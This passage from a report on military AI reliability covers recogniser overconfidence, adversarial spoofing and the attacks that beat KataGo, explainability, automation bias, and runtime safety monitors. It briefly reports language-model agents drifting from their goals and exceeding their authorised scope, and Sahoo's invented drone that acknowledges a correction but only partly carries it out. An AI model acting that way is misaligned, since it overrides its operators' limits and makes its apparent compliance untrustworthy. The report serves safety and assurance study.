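The Air Force program's confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured this kind of overconfidence in 16 image-processing networks in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They trained a simple final layer for each network on clean satellite and aerial images, then tested it on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur.

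Their main measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A recogniser that is always 90% confident but right 25% of the time has a calibration error of 0.65.

On clean images the networks averaged 84% accuracy, with a calibration error of about 0.04. Accuracy then fell as follows:

| Corruption | Accuracy at grade 3 of 5 | Accuracy at grade 5 of 5 |
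|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

The heaviest cloud covered the whole picture, so poor accuracy is unsurprising, but it is worrying that the networks' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Calibration errors under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost every network was overconfident. Training first on satellite or aerial imagery didn't help. At grade 3, networks trained this way had an average calibration error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for those that had first learned from everyday photographs.

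A standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a fixed number before the softmax step. In the earlier example with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, dividing by two lowers the confidence in "tank" from 0.84 to 0.63. But engineers choose the divisor using clean images, so it does not account for cloud. In the tests, temperature scaling left the specialised networks' error at grade 3 cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403. A more elaborate method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

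Lehmann and colleagues also set aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, much as an operator might refer doubtful cases to someone else. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the images became more corrupted. The same weakness affects any rule that lets a weapon fire only above a certain confidence score.

These tests used artificial corruptions, and most of the images showed land use rather than weapons or vehicles. The results might also have differed if engineers had retrained every layer of the networks instead of only the last. Still, they suggest that a warning about unfamiliar conditions has to come from something other than the confidence score. One option is to compare a network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine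 Learning Models* (2026) emphasises that any such monitor must also be fast. In the invented missile engagement, a warning that took a minute would arrive after the operator's 45 seconds had run out.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported Pentagon concern that an enemy could make a recogniser detect targets that weren't there or miss real ones. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already fooled an image recogniser with a physical object. It labelled their 3D-printed plastic turtle a rifle from most angles, though people still saw a turtle.

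Such demonstrations often give the attacker advantages that a real enemy would lack. RAND notes that many of its experiments assumed an attacker who knew how the recogniser worked and could alter the digital image directly. It calls this a best case for the attacker and warns that success rates apply only to the model under attack. On a battlefield, the enemy would usually have to change a real object's appearance without a copy of the software, and the change would have to work despite weather, distance and movement. Capturing an intact weapon could remove some of those obstacles.

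Defences are also hard to assess. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences and got around all of them by designing an attack for each. The inventors had tested their defences, but not against an attacker who had studied them carefully enough. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which supported work on defences and produced public tools for testing them. These tools make weak defences easier to expose.

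### Go programs with a hidden weakness

The board game Go provides a clear example of excellent average performance hiding a serious weakness. KataGo, a program that learned largely by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the new program.

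The opposing program won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo underestimated the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Such positions are rare in ordinary play, so the problem was hard to see from KataGo's excellent record.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on examples of the trap, repeatedly trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and built a program with a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same trap.

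A weapon's weaknesses may be harder to find, because an enemy may see it only a few times and under poor conditions, while the attackers could play a huge number of games against an exact copy of the Go program. But a Go program is also easier to defend than a weapon, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and engineers can generate as many practice games as their computing resources allow. If they couldn't remove a known weakness under those conditions, a high win rate in simulated combat is weak evidence that a weapon has no such weaknesses.

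### Language-model agents for command and control

Command and control is the work of directing forces, including planning, allocating units and tracking events. Armed forces are considering using agents built on language models for this work. Mistakes in it are harder to score than mislabeled images.

Speed can make checking harder. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an American exercise, DASH-2, in which AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for striking a set of targets. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, so the time saved depends on how quickly people can recognise a bad plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force battle-management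 official named Cropsey favours narrow uses of AI because operators then have a fair idea of what the results should look like.

In their 2026 review of test methods, Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions that agents weaken. For example, testers normally group similar actions and test one from each group. An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the main force's screening unit an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign a unit, so testers might put them in the same group, but only the second leaves the main force exposed.

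Testers also normally control what information a system receives. An agent that chooses its own sources may consult different ones when testers change the scenario, so the testers can't tell whether the scenario or the new information changed the result. The agent's objective may also shift. If it moves a unit to a new task, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the order can look the same in both cases.

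Richard and colleagues infer most of these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. They ran no tests of their own, and secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. But they draw on experiments with civilian systems. These found that language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings users expect to make them consistent, and that agents can drift from their assigned goals. General-purpose agents also exceeded their authorised scope when their developers tested them in 2026.

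Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control continuously during a mission. The central measure, the Control Quality Score, is the lowest of six scores between 0 and 1. They cover:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of an order matches the operator's meaning
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction
- how far its beliefs differ from the operator's
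- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains
- how recently it and the operator confirmed its status
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently

Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they must fall back on a predefined safe behaviour.

In Sahoo's example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to surveillance drones, and the commander tells them to ignore the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Dividing the actual change by the intended change gives 0.4, below the 0.6 that Sahoo requires for moderate corrections. Testers could measure this ratio in a real trial to detect agents that accept orders without properly carrying them out.

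The mission and its numbers are invented, so they don't show that the score would work. The numbers also appear inconsistent. The score for the remaining allowance of irreversible actions drops to 0.71, and under Sahoo's formula it can't rise again unless someone enlarges the allowance. Yet the overall score, which can't exceed any of its six parts, later recovers to 0.86. The interpretation score is also hard to put into practice because it requires expressing the distance between two meanings as a number. Sahoo's thresholds therefore need experimental testing before a commander could rely on them.

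### Applying laboratory results to fielded weapons

Armed forces keep most of their training images and performance figures secret. Safdar and colleagues blame confidentiality for the shortage of large collections of infrared images of military vehicles. This shortage is one reason researchers reuse old collections or photograph civilian cars and lorries.

A fielded recogniser could do much better than the ones in these tests because it may have more training images, several sensors and information about the viewing angle. Its task may also be easier. Shaya's tests counted mistaking one model of bus for another as an error, but that mistake would be harmless in a weapon that only had to tell tanks from buses. The 22.8% accuracy on new scenes therefore does not measure how often a real weapon would choose the wrong target.

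But a recogniser could also do worse in the field. Each of Shaya's radar images was already cropped around a single vehicle. A weapon has to find vehicles itself, perhaps when they are partly hidden, and an enemy will try to make that harder.

The laboratory results are more useful for deciding what buyers should ask. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy means little if the test images came from the same places, distances and angles as the training images. Buyers can ask for separate results on new scenes and longer distances, with calibration figures for each condition. They can also ask what the recogniser does with objects missing from its training data.

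DARPA has started a programme closer to this need, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. It aims to build a specialist team that attacks AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, using physical, electronic and digital methods. Its findings could reveal far more about real weapons than tests on public images can, but the Pentagon has reason not to publish them because they could help adversaries defeat its weapons.

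## Whether explanations help operators

A recogniser's confidence score can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply, so an operator can't rely on the score alone to spot a wrong label. An explanation might help. If the software showed that it had labelled a lorry a tank because of the mud around it, the operator could reject the label.

DARPA pursued this idea in its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into building more explainable models, designing interfaces for the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

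### Who needs the explanation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing on the programme, Gunning (2017) listed questions that a user might have for an AI system, including "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" He attributed them all to one user, but on a weapons programme they would come from different people with very different amounts of time.

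An engineer debugging a recogniser wants to correct an error, and has days to look for its cause in the weights and the training pictures. A reviewer deciding whether to approve the weapon mostly wants to know when it fails, and can spend weeks on test results. An operator wants to know whether the label on the screen is right, and in the invented missile engagement had 45 seconds to find out.

An earlier briefing for prospective contractors, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomy. According to Salmanowitz's *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), DARPA expected operators to try out an autonomous system in simulation, read its explanations, and decide which tasks to give it. Salmanowitz calls them operators, but they have time to think, so their position is closer to the reviewer's.

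### Ways to explain one picture

Suppose a lorry is parked on muddy ground with a long pipe on its roof, and a recogniser labels it a tank with a confidence of 0.84. Researchers can investigate the mistake in several ways.

The most common is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the label. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the raw tank score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Imagine a picture with only two pixels, one on the pipe and one on the mud, and a recogniser that calculates

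tank score = 2 × pipe pixel + 5 × mud pixel

The gradient is 2 for the pipe pixel and 5 for the mud pixel, so the heat map highlights the mud. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. If the pipe pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the mud pixel 0.2, the results are 1.8 and 1.0, and the map highlights the pipe. Both maps are correct, but the first shows which pixel the score is most sensitive to, and the second shows which pixel contributed more to this score. Someone who doesn't know which kind of map is on the screen could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

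Plain gradients can also miss an important pixel. Suppose the tank score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in the pipe pixel, but stops rising once the brightness reaches 0.5. The score is then 1. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the pipe blank even though the pipe produced the whole score. A method known as integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank picture and gradually brightening it into the real one:

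contribution of a pixel = (its value − its value in the blank picture) × average gradient along the way

The average gradient here is about 1.11, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 1, which is the full score.

Other methods alter the picture and leave the model's internal workings alone. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study (Puscas, 2022), describes a popular one, LIME, which changes parts of the input, measures how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. If covering the pipe lowers the model's confidence that the lorry is a tank from 0.84 to 0.79, and covering the mud lowers it to 0.31, the mud contributed more. Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable. One possible reason is that a picture with a grey patch over it is an unfamiliar input.

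Software can also explain a label by comparing the picture with training examples. A recogniser converts each picture into a list of numbers before it calculates the scores, and a program can find the training pictures whose lists are closest to the lorry's. If it finds five tanks, all on muddy ground, an engineer may notice that mud is the common factor, while an operator may be reassured by seeing five tanks. The program will find five nearest pictures even for an object unlike anything in the training data.

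Concept-based explanations start from an idea that a person has chosen, such as "mud". Engineers collect pictures with and without mud, and find the direction in the recogniser's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. They then shift the numbers for the lorry picture slightly in that direction and check whether the tank score rises. If it rises for most pictures of vehicles, the recogniser probably relies on mud. The method gives reviewers an answer in words they can understand, but only if somebody already suspected mud.

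Engineers can also build a model that is simple enough to read. Such a model might add 3 points for tracks and 2 for a gun, subtract 4 for wheels, and label anything above 3 points a tank. If it gave the lorry 5 points, anyone could see that it had mistaken the pipe for a gun and the muddy wheels for tracks. But the model still needs something to detect the tracks and the gun in the pixels, usually another learned recogniser. Puscas describes readable models as far less powerful than opaque ones. The loss is larger for camera images than for a radar track, where a few measurements such as speed and heading carry most of the information. Some researchers try to make models both readable and powerful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image recogniser designed so that people can see the influence of each patch of the picture.

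### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They started at the output and worked back layer by layer, comparing the heat maps before and after. They used a large network that recognises everyday photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing.

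| Method | What it calculates | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much each pixel would change the score | Clear change |
| GradCAM | How much features in a late layer would change the score | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | A gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
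| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Each pixel's contribution to the score | Similar shape, but scrambled positive and negative values |

The two-pixel picture shows how a map can keep its shape when the model has changed completely. Suppose the random weights are −3 for the pipe and 4 for the mud. Multiplying them by brightness gives −2.7 and 0.8. The pipe now counts against the tank label, but it still has the stronger colour because it is bright in the picture, so someone who looked only at the shape of the map would not notice the change.

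In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, which made the networks' answers look well founded.

The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. The guided maps looked strikingly similar to that output. People expect a good explanation to follow the object's outline, so they may find a map convincing even if it contains almost no information about the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that some of the methods that failed had performed very well on other measures of quality.

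*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, arguing that whether a method passes depends on the pictures and the task. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects. One network learned to name the first object and another the second, so a good map should highlight only the object its network had to name. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct heat map for an ordinary picture would look like.

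Developers can still use the original tests as a minimum standard. The maps from the patch-based recogniser in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* changed greatly when its designers randomised the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors, which must find an object as well as name it. Detection is closer to a weapon's task, and a buyer could require the same tests on a military detector.

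Passing the test shows that a heat map depends on the model, but the map may still be a poor explanation. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a recogniser examined a photograph of a dog, and the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A heat map shows which pixels were influential, but not how the recogniser interpreted them. The maps for "tank" and "truck" might both highlight the front of the lorry, which would give an operator no reason to prefer either label.

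An enemy might also tamper with explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers manipulated heat maps. A decoy might therefore produce both a false label and a convincing explanation for it.

### Experiments with people

Even a faithful explanation can lead to more unintended engagements. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 recommendations to fire, of which 90 are right, and an operator accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She fires at 72 real targets and 4 wrong ones. If explanations make every recommendation look more convincing, and her acceptance rates rise to 90% and 70%, she fires at 81 real targets and 7 wrong ones. Her correct decisions, which include rejecting wrong recommendations, rise from 78 to 84 even though she attacks more wrong targets. Researchers therefore need to report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, as well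 as overall accuracy.

Puscas warns that explanations can persuade people to accept results they should have checked, and can reinforce mistaken beliefs about how a system works. Drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. These risks are a reason for caution about explanations in weapons, though Puscas thinks much more research is needed on which kinds of information suit which military operations.

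Two related experiments with a military task show how people treat a machine's advice when it comes without an explanation.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

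People changed their answer after 23% of all recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people rely on it more without making them better at judging when they should.

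Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where a participant could check the answer by looking carefully. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

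The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

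Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as excessive distrust of algorithms. The figure is probably far too high. The researchers describe counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which cadets were already right, received advice that agreed with them, and had nothing to change.

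A more useful finding is that cadets responded to a single sentence about testing. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as well tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The sentence couldn't improve anyone's accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. But an honest sentence about a real system might help trained people decide how much to rely on its advice, and would take only a second or two to read.

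Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in a real crew, because participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the recommendation. On many consoles the software's label appears first, and the operator may never form an independent opinion. The cadets were also students answering an online survey, with no other tasks to manage and under no threat from an approaching missile.

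### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that armed forces expect too much from explanations. He points out that most autonomous weapons in service contain little or no AI. The user of a radar-homing missile, for example, mainly needs to know when it will and won't work.

Wood then considers weapons that do use opaque AI. If nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. Developers could list beforehand everything that might affect its decisions, but a complete list would be too long to use and a short one would leave out something important. If the weapon is supervised, an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably omit the subtle factors behind a mistake, while a full one would take too long to read and might require a computer scientist's training to understand.

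He also expects side effects. Officials may treat explainability as a "check box" and approve a weapon that nobody can supervise well. Commanders may assume that someone trained on one explainable system can take over another.

Wood's alternative is to treat the operator as a handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. He describes his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing, each with a different meaning. Wood can tell them apart and predict what Buddy will do next. A stranger could read in a guide that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows food is nearby, but wouldn't know how fast he normally sniffs. Wood therefore wants each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it from early on.

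The comparison has limits. A software update may change a recogniser's behaviour overnight, while a dog's habits don't change that fast. The handler's experience also comes from conditions the system has already worked in, so it is least useful in the unfamiliar conditions where learned systems tend to fail. An army that launches 500 munitions at once can't give each one a handler, although if they all ran identical software, a crew could learn from one how the others behave.

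Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith, set their weapons to avoid false targets even if that means missing real ones, and don't let the weapons learn during use. These assumptions matter most for approval, because a reviewer who can't be sure that a supplier has looked hard for faults needs an independent way to look for them.

### What reviewers and commanders can gain

Salmanowitz argues for giving reviewers explanations of a weapon's behaviour. During simulated tests, reviewers could see which objects the weapon had recognised, which cues it had prioritised, and how it had dealt with something new. They could then spend less time arguing about whether anyone can predict the weapon's behaviour and more on whether it is accurate enough. Commanders could check that the weapon was taking account of the factors they had specified. Salmanowitz made this argument before DARPA's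 programme had finished, and says that it depends on the success of such research.

This argument is fairly strong if reviewers treat an explanation as a clue to test. Suppose a reviewer examines heat maps for 200 vehicles labelled as tanks and finds that in 60 of them the ground is brighter than the vehicle. The recogniser may depend on the ground, but the heat maps may also be misleading, so she orders a new test with tanks on roads and lorries on mud. If accuracy falls sharply, she has confirmed a fault that the original test pictures hid, without having to trust the heat maps. She might never have thought of that test without them.

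Salmanowitz also suggests that a weapon might attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. This is riskier because, if the recogniser fails to detect the civilians beside a target, the same software may produce an explanation stating that no civilians are present, and the attack will go ahead. A second sensor that makes different mistakes would be a better check.

People disagree about how explanations would affect responsibility. Salmanowitz thinks they would make it easier to trace a failure to whoever decided to give the weapon its task. Puscas worries that if an AI system were fully explainable, all the blame could fall on the operator, who in theory had the information needed to stop the system. That would be unfair to an operator who had only ten seconds to read the explanation. People also disagree, separately, about whether the law requires explanations at all.

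The evidence that explanations help is strongest for engineers. They have time to check an explanation method against a randomised model and to confirm what it suggests by changing the data and testing again, and Wood agrees that they benefit. For reviewers and commanders, Salmanowitz's argument is more persuasive than Wood's doubts, but only when tests accompany the explanations, and it rests more on reasoning than on experiments with real reviewers. Wood's doubts are probably justified for operators in the middle of an engagement, because they can't check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and a persuasive one may lead them to accept a wrong label.

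The same operators may still benefit from explanations before or after an engagement. Puscas thinks explanations can improve a person's understanding of a system when there is time to study them. For example, a crew could study the lorries that its recogniser had mistaken for tanks and learn to doubt the "tank" label when the ground is muddy.

### What to show an operator with seconds to decide

Puscas distinguishes an explanation of what a system has already done from a display of what it is doing now, and considers the display more valuable for decisions in combat. She says an interface should let the operator observe the system's current status, predict what it will do next, and redirect it.

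In the invented missile engagement, the console could show the object's measured speed, height and direction beside the label "cruise missile", so the operator can see what the radar recorded and what the software inferred. It could also display a warning that the battery will launch in 30 seconds unless someone stops it. A clearly marked control could let the operator hold fire on that one track without shutting down the defence against everything else.

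The display should also help with what psychologists call situation awareness, which has three levels. The operator first perceives the basic facts, then understands what they mean for the mission, and then predicts what will happen next. The large screens on the Vincennes failed at the first level because they didn't show altitude in real time. At the second level, the battery's console could show that the object is inside a corridor reserved for returning friendly jets. At the third, it could mark the object's expected position 30 seconds ahead.

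Some designers have proposed showing the probability that an object is a legitimate target, such as 87%. Puscas doubts that this helps. The operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough to fire, what the other 13% means, and whether she would have decided differently if the screen had displayed "13% uncertain". The other 13% could also include alternatives with very different consequences, such as a decoy or a friendly jet. A warning such as "possible friendly jet, no transponder reply" identifies the mistake that matters most and suggests an action, such as calling the airfield.

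Uncertainty is still worth showing in some form. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. For a learned recogniser, it would be useful to show whether current conditions resemble those in its tests. An operator can read a warning such as "Not tested in snow" in a second and know to give the recogniser's label less weight.

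Designers also need to know which job the operator is trying to do. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it at whatever they needed to see, and had little interest in flying the aircraft. Designers responded with controls that removed the need to adjust roll, pitch and yaw directly. But simplifying a display doesn't always make it clearer. Many of the experts Puscas cites think that removing information from a screen only hides a system's complexity from the people who have to deal with it.

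More reliable automation can make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has watched a system get 1,000 labels right has little reason to examine the next one closely. Puscas adds that people can't stay alert indefinitely while watching a screen where almost nothing happens. Proposed remedies include messages that prompt operators to check the system's status and tasks that require them to search for particular objects or anomalies. One expert told Puscas that the tasks have to be meaningful.

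One meaningful task for the operator would be to identify some tracks before the software's label appears, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would keep her in practice and give her an identification of her own to compare with the software's. It would also take several seconds, so a crew would probably do it with routine traffic and skip it during an attack.

An interface can't make up for poor training. An engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew can't tell when to intervene. Even a well-trained crew can run out of time. If ten objects approach together and the crew has 45 seconds, it has 4.5 seconds for each, too little to question every label. The crew then has to rely on limits it set earlier, such as the directions and speeds that automatic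 fire covers. The console should keep those limits visible and let the operator stop all launches with a single action.

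## Design features that prevent or limit unintended engagements

Crews under attack depend heavily on limits set beforehand, so engineers list what could go wrong and look for ways to make each mishap less likely or less harmful.

### Hazard analysis and safety cases

The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety. Engineers first identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a mishap. They rate each hazard by the mishap's severity and likelihood, then try to reduce the risk. Under the standard, removing a hazard by design ranks above adding a safety device, which ranks above relying on warnings or training. For a missile battery near an airfield, moving the launchers out of range of the landing corridor would be better than teaching the crew about returning jets.

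Engineers can use the record of similar gearboxes to estimate how often one will break, but software doesn't wear out. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's statement that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard. The examples below apply its five categories to the invented missile battery.

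| Control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hazard, with no safe way for anyone or anything else to intervene in time | Launches as soon as it labels a track hostile |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Launches after 30 seconds unless someone stops it |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete the command, with several independent safeguards | Recommends a launch that the operator checks against separate sources |
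| 4. Influential | Supplies information that people use, but a mishap doesn't follow directly from an error | Summarises last week's air traffic |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | Prints the cleaning rota |

*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this grading as unique to the American standard. Software in a lower-numbered category has more control, so engineers must do more to assure its reliability. They combine the category with the severity of the mishap to get a criticality index, which determines the minimum analysis and testing. At the highest level, they examine the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. According to a presentation to NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the team uses the results to reassess the hazard's risk,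 or assigns a risk level from a table in the standard if it hasn't completed the work.

This system of categories works only if engineers are realistic about who can intervene. In the Tornado case the crew had almost no independent information with which to check the label, so the fact that a person controlled the launch may not justify category 3. Code review is also less useful for learned software. It may confirm that a learned recogniser multiplies and adds correctly, but what the recogniser treats as a tank depends on its weights.

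Engineers also draw fault trees, which trace a mishap back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Another NDIA presentation recommends the cautious practice of setting the probability of a software failure to one when nobody has provided analysis to justify a lower figure. Suppose that a battery can shoot down a friendly jet only if the software mislabels the jet, the operator accepts the label and a separate block on firing into the landing corridor fails. If the operator accepts 1 wrong label in 5 and the block fails once in 100 times, the cautious calculation is

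1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

or one shootdown for every 500 friendly jets. Good evidence that the software mislabels only 1 jet in 1,000 would lower the estimate to 1 in 500,000. Both calculations assume that the failures are independent, so a power cut that disabled both the block and the operator's display would make them too optimistic.

A safety case uses all this evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular place. For the battery, the main claim might be that it can guard this airfield without posing an unacceptable risk to friendly aircraft. Engineers could support that with narrower claims that friendly jets return through the corridor, that the battery can't fire into it, and that the crew can stop a launch elsewhere. They would back these claims with radar recordings, tests of the firing block, and exercises.

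A reviewer should then look for what the argument leaves out, such as a damaged jet that returns outside the corridor without a working radio. The block could pass every test and still not protect that jet's pilot.

### How runtime assurance works

Some safety limits are simple enough for a computer to enforce while a system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how runtime assurance enforces them. The complex controller that does the main job may be a person or a neural network. At each step:

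1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. It checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The monitor has to check whether the system can still recover, because failure may become unavoidable before the system breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but braking can't stop it in time.

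Engineers can express this with a function h that is zero or more for recoverable states and negative for all others. For a car approaching a wall, one choice is

h = distance to the wall − speed² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the number of metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the wall, h is 25.

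A barrier condition keeps h from becoming negative. A common form is

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive number that the engineers choose. In words, the system may approach the edge of the recoverable states only slowly when it is close to that edge, and may not move any closer once it gets there. With k set to 1 per second, the car at 50 metres may still accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared. At 35 metres and the same speed, it must brake at half strength or harder. At 25 metres it must brake fully.

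That version changes the controller's action as little as possible. The older Simplex architecture switches to the backup when h falls to a small safety margin. (Hobbs and colleagues reverse this inequality in one example, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear.) For complicated vehicles, engineers may be unable to calculate all the recoverable states in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position and check that the whole path is safe and ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain, such as a circular holding pattern for an aircraft.

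The monitor is useful for learned systems mainly because it doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network every month without verifying the monitor again.

But the monitor depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If worn brakes can slow the car at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 25 metres will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as an addition to other evidence of safety, and don't want it used to excuse an untrustworthy controller.

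### A monitor that saves pilots

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a runtime monitor with a human pilot as the complex controller. It uses the aircraft's navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict where a recovery manoeuvre would take the jet. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

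In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled back harder on the controls himself.

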